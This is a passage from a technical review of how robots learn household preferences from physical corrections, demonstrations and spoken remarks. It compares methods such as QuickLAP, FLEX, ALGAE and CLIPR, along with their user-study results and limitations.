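|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Understanding (seven-point scale) | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Ease of use (seven-point scale) | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Average rank (3 is most preferred) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |

This time the combination had significantly lower error than either alternative, and participants ranked it significantly higher than both. "Language only" lost almost all of its advantage over corrections.

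The researchers attribute this to what people said. The simulated user's remarks mostly named or implied the thing to avoid, whereas non-experts often asked for a manoeuvre, such as "move to the right lane". The car had no feature for being in the right lane. Its lane feature measured how well it stayed in the middle of its current lane. The driver probably wanted to get away from a cone. If the language model detects that a remark doesn't fit any feature, it reports low confidence, and the update relies mainly on the steering. The "language only" version can't fall back on the steering. The experts may have avoided the problem because they knew what kind of remark the system could use, although the study didn't test this.

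The correction can also help when the computer mishears a remark. One participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model interpreted it correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coins. In another case, the remark had to compensate for a mistaken correction, because the driver said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle. In the worked example, that mistake would change Δφ from 0.5 to −0.5. A confident reading of the remark would still raise the cone weight by 1.77, but a vague one would lower it by 0.27.

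This protection depends on the language model reporting low confidence when it is guessing. Suppose it interprets "move to the right lane" as a request for better lane-keeping, with 76 per cent confidence. With a suggested shift of 2, the lane weight would rise by about 1.8, even though the driver had just steered out of the middle of the lane. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the model's confidence is reasonably accurate but have not tested what happens when it isn't.

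The simulations also overestimated the benefit. On the three roads used in the study, QuickLAP's average error was 0.21 with the simulated driver and 0.46 with real drivers. With the simulated driver, corrections alone gave an error of 0.45. The simulated and real figures may not be strictly comparable, since the number of corrections may have differed. But any claim about language feedback that relies on scripted remarks probably overstates the benefit to a similar degree, including several results in earlier sections, such as the comparisons for which a program wrote all the reasons.

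### What the second input costs

Talking while steering could be harder than steering alone, but this study can't show how much harder, because participants did both with all three methods. The methods differed only in the calculation afterwards. The ease-of-use score doesn't measure the added effort either, because it combines the statements that the robot needed minimal corrections and that the person had to keep correcting it. The small, statistically non-significant differences in this score therefore concern how often people had to step in. To measure the added effort of speaking, the study would need a condition in which people steer in silence, and everyone would have to fill in a workload questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX.

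Recording a remark took about a second, transcribing it took one or two, and each call to the language model took between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds. The total delay is roughly 3 to 6 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 40 to 80 metres. The driver's own steering deals with the cone in front, so the delay matters only if another cone follows closely. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models and transcription on the device could bring the delay below a second.

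A correction also requires someone to be there, watching and able to use their hands. This rules out many of the people with paralysis who took part in the kitchen study, unless they can operate a joystick or a similar control. The method needs a list of features prepared in advance, so it can't learn about an object the engineers left out.

The drivers all copied a style the researchers had chosen, so, as in several earlier studies, they weren't teaching their own preferences. In that style, cones mattered about 13 to 16 times as much as lane position.

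### A sentence with a demonstration

Demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way as pushes, since the robot can't tell which parts of the movement were deliberate. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to identify the parts of a demonstration that the robot should ignore. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning.

At every moment, the robot receives 19 numbers that describe the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks the numbers that matter. For "Stay away from the laptop", these are the positions of the hand and the laptop.

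The program could simply delete the other numbers, but then any mistake by GPT-4o would remove information that the robot needs. Instead, it adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the reward network if the score changes:

penalty = sum over irrelevant numbers j of |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

Here s is the full list of numbers and r is the reward. The penalty trains the network to ignore the numbers marked irrelevant, but the demonstrations can still outweigh it if one of those numbers matters. In simulation, deleting numbers worked poorly when GPT-4o's marks were imperfect, but the penalty still worked. A network that received the sentence without the marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to become equally accurate.

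The demonstration can also clarify an incomplete instruction. If the person only says "Stay away", GPT-5 compares their movement with the shortest path between the same two points. A wide curve around the laptop suggests that they meant the laptop. With shortened instructions such as "Stay close" or "Table", the model recovered the full meaning 76 per cent of the time. There were only three objects and two directions to choose from, so a robot that asked "From the laptop?" could probably do better, though asking would take a few seconds. Hwang and colleagues also trained the reward network on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the later results look slightly better than they would in ordinary use.

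Most of the savings are in set-up. For the test on a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. At 17 seconds each, the average in Merker and colleagues' study, guiding the arm would take almost six hours. The trained network could then score movements for new preferences from a sentence alone, so a later user might not have to demonstrate anything.

In the simulated preferences, though, each of five features could only be good, bad or irrelevant, with no degrees in between. The careful and the hurried coffee drinkers would both ask the robot to stay away from the laptop, and the network would give them the same movement.

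### When people decide to step in

Learning from corrections also assumes that people correct a robot when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people, who each watched an arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes and could push it whenever they liked. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for half of the participants and 25 per cent for the other half. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a fixed script.

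| | Competent robot | Clumsy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust a competent robot to carry on. They suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. When the arm took ordinary, efficient paths, people corrected the competent robot with 14 per cent of the path left and the clumsy one with 5 per cent left.

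A robot that treats silence as approval would therefore mistake a patient owner's tolerance of failures for approval. By the rates in the table, about a quarter of the clumsy robot's uncorrected attempts would have been failures, compared with 1 per cent for the competent robot. (The paper gives 4 and 7 per cent, which doesn't fit its other figures.) The update rules in this section avoid this mistake because they change nothing when nobody pushes. But they also learn from unnecessary corrections, which become more common as the robot improves.

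Some participants watched legible motion, in which the arm exaggerates its path so that people can guess its goal early, but this didn't significantly reduce either kind of mistake. Pushing harder was only weakly related to placing the shape more precisely, so force is a poor guide to how much the robot should trust a push.

A remark might show that a correction was only a precaution. If a person pushed the robot and said "I thought you were going for the red hole," a language model that interpreted the remark correctly could keep the robot from changing its weights. Participants in this study only pushed, so it remains to be tested whether people's remarks also become more critical as a robot improves.

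## Making one remark count in later situations

Most of the methods so far reduce the effort of teaching a robot one preference in one setting, but a new setting requires more teaching. Someone who has taught a robot to carry coffee around the laptop in the study doesn't want to start again when there is a phone on the kitchen table. A remark can help because it often includes a reason, and the reason may also apply to new objects and rooms.

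### Why a lesson fails in the next room

Suppose a laptop and a bowl stand side by side on the left of a table, and the owner demonstrates several times how to carry a cup of coffee past them on the right. The robot's list of features includes distance from the bowl but not distance from the laptop, so it fits the demonstrations by giving the bowl a large weight. This works while the two objects stay together. If someone moves the laptop to the right, the robot will avoid the bowl and carry the coffee over the keyboard. More demonstrations with the old arrangement wouldn't have helped, because avoiding the bowl explains them as well as avoiding the laptop does.

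Researchers call it feature misspecification when a robot's list of features lacks something the person cares about, or contains something irrelevant that varies along with it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposed that a robot should learn less from a correction that its known features explain poorly. That limits the damage, but someone still has to find the missing feature.

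Giving the robot every available number doesn't solve the problem. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) taught a simulated arm from demonstrations, using all 97 numbers that described each moment. After they moved the laptop, the arm scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible movement) to 1 (the best), the same as a random baseline.

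The paper's own method, ALGAE, scored 0.93. It starts with a single feature, distance to the goal, and plans a movement. GPT-4o then compares this movement with the person's demonstration, proposes the missing feature that best explains the difference, and writes code to calculate it. ALGAE repeats this process until the planned movement matches the demonstration. In the tests, it checked the match against the true features, which a robot in a home wouldn't know.

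People can also clear up the ambiguity by changing the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a harmless cup beside a laptop. None of the four models they tested learned that only the laptop mattered when they corrected the robot arm's path, but one did when they kept the path fixed and moved the laptop instead. They made all the corrections themselves and didn't test whether a few words would have worked as well.

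### One remark, three edits

ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, which researchers at MIT and New York University published in October 2026, describes a method called FLEX that can also broaden and remove them. Suppose the robot's list contains distance to the goal and distance to a bowl, and the owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o then edits the list in three steps:

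1. **Add.** The model checks whether the existing features already cover the remark. They don't, so it proposes distance from the laptop and writes the code.
2. **Generalise.** It describes the intent behind the remark in at most two sentences, for example that liquid could damage a device. It compares each feature with this intent and broadens "laptop" to "electronic objects".
3. **Mask.** It considers the features one at a time and removes any that the task doesn't need. Here it drops the bowl.

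The second step depends on the reason given for the instruction. In the arm tests, every object came with a list of properties. The laptop was rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone was lightweight, metal and electronic. "Stay away from the laptop" alone could lead the robot to avoid all metal objects, including spoons. The word "spill" in the reason points to "electronic" as the relevant property, because coffee ruins a phone but not a spoon.

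The order of the steps also matters. If generalising came first, there would be no laptop feature to broaden yet, and the robot would end up with a laptop feature that ignored phones. Masking comes last so that the model judges each feature in its final form. Other orders would need a second round of edits to reach a consistent list.

The person still has to give demonstrations to set the weights, because FLEX does not use anything a remark implies about how much a feature matters. For example, "stay even further away from the laptop" would not change the laptop's weight. A short list of features does make the weights easier to learn, because a few demonstrations have to determine only two or three weights instead of about a hundred.

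### Does the edited list work elsewhere?

The first tests used a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle but ignore a fridge, and the remark was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Seven scenarios started with different faults in the feature list, so each needed a different combination of edits. Simulated experts then provided the demonstrations.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives. ALGAE adds features, the masking method lists every feature it can think of and removes the irrelevant ones, and the single prompt asks GPT-4o for a complete new list at once. A score of 1 is the best possible path:

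| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Masking a full list | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The test favours FLEX because the researchers built the scenarios from its three edits, and two of its rivals can make only one of them. The single prompt is the fairest comparison because it could make any edit, but its results were erratic, and it did worst when it only had to add one feature. All four methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model might do better without the separate steps.

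#### A hidden gap

In the next tests, a simulated arm carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near flammable objects or a bowling ball near fragile ones. Each task had five stages, each with one remark and different objects on the table. In the coffee task, the user first mistakenly asked the robot to go near a bowl, then asked it to protect the laptop, then said, "Wait, ignore the bowl now."

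In the fourth stage, a phone overlaps the laptop, so a robot that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone, and the user sees nothing wrong. The problem only appears in the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone and the robot no longer avoids the phone. FLEX broadens the feature to electronics only after the user adds, "Don't spill on my phone too."

In this example, the remark about the laptop didn't lead the robot to protect the phone, so only from the third device on does the person no longer need to make a new remark. Across the three tasks, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two remarks and kept it. The other methods got worse as irrelevant features built up.

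Twelve people then typed five remarks for each of three methods (the study left out the single prompt). They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task, understanding what they wanted and leaving other behaviour unchanged. They rated it significantly higher than masking only for understanding. FLEX was not significantly easier to use than either method. As in several earlier studies, participants taught a preset preference, and they could watch the goal movement as often as they liked.

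The researchers also ran each edit separately 105 times. Adding went wrong in 8.6 per cent of trials, generalising in 5.7 per cent and masking in 3.8 per cent. If these errors are independent, about one remark in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. Some wrong edits do no harm at first but may cause trouble in a later scene, as the missing phone did. Showing the user the new list after each remark would make these errors easier to catch.

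### Working out the reason from behaviour

People don't always give a reason. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for one in changes in a person's behaviour. Suppose someone tells a robot to throw away a can and steers it straight past a shirt on the floor, but another time gives the same instruction and steers it around a drill. The instruction can't explain the difference. Their method gives GPT-4 descriptions of both scenes, tells it that the behaviour changed, and asks it for possible hidden preferences, such as avoiding electronics, with a probability for each.

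If no explanation stands out, the robot asks. The program measures this uncertainty with entropy, which is about 0.6 bits when one explanation has a probability of 90 per cent and two others have 5 per cent each, and 2 bits when four explanations are equally likely. The researchers set the threshold for asking at 1.

The robot was first tested on nine common preferences, such as picking ripe tomatoes or keeping away from a hot stove, which it had to guess without asking. It succeeded significantly more often than competing methods on four of them. In another test, a real Spot robot learned to avoid laptops after a person steered it around a drill. Most of its failures occurred because the vision system couldn't describe an object.

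Twelve people described personal preferences, such as a favourite food, in a sentence. Robots that used these descriptions did better than robots that guessed. Participants also found describing their preferences this way less demanding and less frustrating than choosing the relevant features from a list, which the researchers acknowledge is unsurprising. Unlike most participants in the studies so far, these people expressed their own preferences, although the researchers had described the situations.

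### Keeping preferences as written rules

A robot can also keep what it has learned as text. TidyBot, which Wu, Antonova and colleagues presented in 2023, tidies a home according to its owner's habits. A language model derives general rules from a few examples of where things go. If the owner puts socks and a T-shirt in a drawer, for instance, the rule might be that clothes go in the drawer. TidyBot depends on the examples it receives and never asks questions.

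CLIPR, a method that Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) describe in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, gets its rules from a conversation. A language model reads sample tasks, finds how the options differ and asks the user about those differences. One user wanted drinks "Cold, always" and no caffeine after 2 p.m. The model turned this into numbered rules, including "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine." That rule is slightly stricter than the user's request, since it excludes a coffee at 1:30 p.m., but the user can read it and correct it.

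In simulations, the methods chose between written options on behalf of invented users. The table shows how often they picked the preferred one:

| Task | CLIPR | TidyBot's method | No information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| Putting objects away | 48% | 36% | 28% |
| Fetching items | 67% | 31% | 31% |

Thirty people then answered up to five questions each for CLIPR and for GATE, a system that rereads the conversation instead of writing rules. On familiar kinds of kitchen decisions, CLIPR was right 84 per cent of the time and GATE 70 per cent. On unfamiliar ones, with new objects, social occasions or settings outside the kitchen, CLIPR was right 87 per cent of the time and GATE 85 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Writing rules therefore added little in the situations where a reusable record should matter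 most. Most of the benefit came from the conversation. Still, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that their rules were accurate, and other language models could often use the same rules.

CLIPR also needs the user to accept or reject every decision so that it can detect when its rules stop working. The simulations took these judgements from the answer key, so they don't show whether people would keep providing them.

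### From words to positions

A robot that handles objects has to turn a rule into positions, and it can lose the rule's meaning in doing so. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), Kotapati, Gao and Lin had 12 people watch a robot arm place an object in a container that already held two others. Participants gave corrections to the placement either to a human expert, who steered the arm remotely, or to a voice agent, which matched keywords to distances and directions without using a language model. The robot then applied the correction to a new arrangement.

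People used fewer words with the agent than with the expert, significantly so in two of the three tasks. They had a card listing the commands the agent accepted and gave it a single instruction, but they could keep talking while the expert worked, so the difference doesn't show that people naturally speak more briefly to machines. Despite the difference in word count, the two methods produced equivalent results right after the correction for packing objects tightly or loosely and for grouping related ones. The study did not establish equivalence for protecting a fragile object from a heavy one.

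After the rearrangement, grouping got significantly worse with the voice agent, which had stored "Group it with Object 2" as a fixed distance and direction from Object 2. The study scores grouping by dividing the new object's distance from the unrelated object by the sum of its distances from that object and Object 2. If the new object is 5 centimetres from Object 2 and 15 from the unrelated object, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. If the unrelated object then moves to a point 5 centimetres from the stored position, the score falls to 0.5, even though the robot has followed its rule exactly.

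The expert's corrections used the same format, but their scores didn't fall significantly. The expert may have happened to choose positions that suited the new arrangement better. A rule that stored the purpose, such as "closer to Object 2 than to anything else", would let the robot calculate a new position for each arrangement.

### When generalising goes too far

A broad rule can also cover things the person never had in mind. "Keep coffee away from electronics" makes sense for phones and tablets, but the coffee machine is electronic too, and the robot has to take the cup there. Broad features also treat everything in a category alike. The example code that FLEX gives to GPT-4o averages over all matching objects, so a cheap calculator counts as much as a laptop. With a fixed weight, three other devices lying safely out of the way would cut the penalty for passing over the laptop to a quarter.

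The right category depends on the person's purpose. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone packing a paintbrush. Modelling clay belongs in the bag too if they are packing art supplies, but not if they are packing painting supplies. The researchers' program uses GPT-4o to infer the purpose by comparing the person's demonstrations with ordinary movements. In tests with more than 50 new objects, it predicted which movement a simulated person would prefer more accurately than methods that compared objects by appearance or name. Those methods confused paintbrushes with broomsticks and toothbrushes. But the researchers warn that the model may choose too broad or too narrow a purpose, and the program has no way to abstain when it is unsure.

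A model can identify a preference as unsuitable for a situation and still apply it. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, gave chat models a list of a user's preferences, some of which didn't suit the situation. When asked only to sort them, Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99 per cent of the unsuitable ones in one test, but it still used unsuitable preferences when asked to write a reply. A second model rated their presence in the replies at 9.4 out of 10. Having Gemma sort the preferences before writing lowered this rating to 1.8, but also lowered the rating for suitable preferences from 8.2 to 6.8.

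These were chatbots, but the problem also affects actions. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that irrelevant memories changed the settings AI agents chose when using software tools. A robot with a long list of rules could have the same weakness, so it would be sensible for it to decide which rules apply before planning a movement.

### Whose taste fills the gaps?

When a remark leaves something out, the language model assumes what people usually want. The FLEX researchers acknowledge that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, someone who sips coffee while typing may want the cup right next to the laptop, and a model that tries to protect electronics would get this wrong.

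Typical preferences are a poor substitute for evidence about the particular user. In an ALGAE test where the robot had to avoid a laptop on the way to a new goal, a language model scored 0.53 when it proposed features from the task description alone and 0.90 when it also had a demonstration to compare against. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) similarly criticizes household agents for falling back on generic habits and missing what is particular to their user.

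Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had people teach a robot about sharp utensils. Even the best guess at a typical preference would have suited only half of them, and the others would have had to notice and correct the mistake.

Having the robot ask when it is unsure solves only part of the problem. Peng, Bobu and colleagues measured higher entropy in a language model's answers to questions such as what someone's favourite food is, so a robot can detect that it should ask. But the model would predict with confidence that people want coffee kept away from their laptops, and the robot would then do the wrong thing for someone who sips while typing. People with unusual preferences on ordinary matters will have to volunteer them, because those are the preferences a robot is least likely to ask about.

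### When people change their minds or disagree

FLEX can handle a change of mind if the user announces it, because GPT-4o receives the earlier remarks along with the new one. That is how "ignore the bowl" cancelled the first instruction. CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same. It accepts a new rule only if the rule fits the decisions since the last update at least as well as the old one. This protects it against bad advice. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed changes.

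The same check would also slow the robot's response to a real change of taste. If the robot has served coffee on 40 mornings and the owner then switches to tea, after five mornings of tea the coffee rule fits 40 of the 45 decisions and the tea rule fits 5. The program would keep rejecting the tea rule until the fortieth morning of tea, however clearly the owner explained the change. Giving recent decisions more weight would shorten the wait, but it would also make a few misleading answers more harmful.

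Reusing remarks is even harder in a shared home. FLEX stores remarks in a plain list without the speakers' names, so one person's request to protect the laptop and another's to take the shortest path would shape the same set of features. *COMMET* (2025) describes a robot that uses GPT-4o to predict, from a user's past choices, how to resolve a conflict with someone else, such as a person occupying the space it needs. The prediction covers only what that user would want, and the other person may want something else. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) handles such disagreements with gradual argumentation, a formal method of weighing arguments for and against each option. Each person must first tell the robot what they want, so the amount of teaching grows with the number of people in the home.
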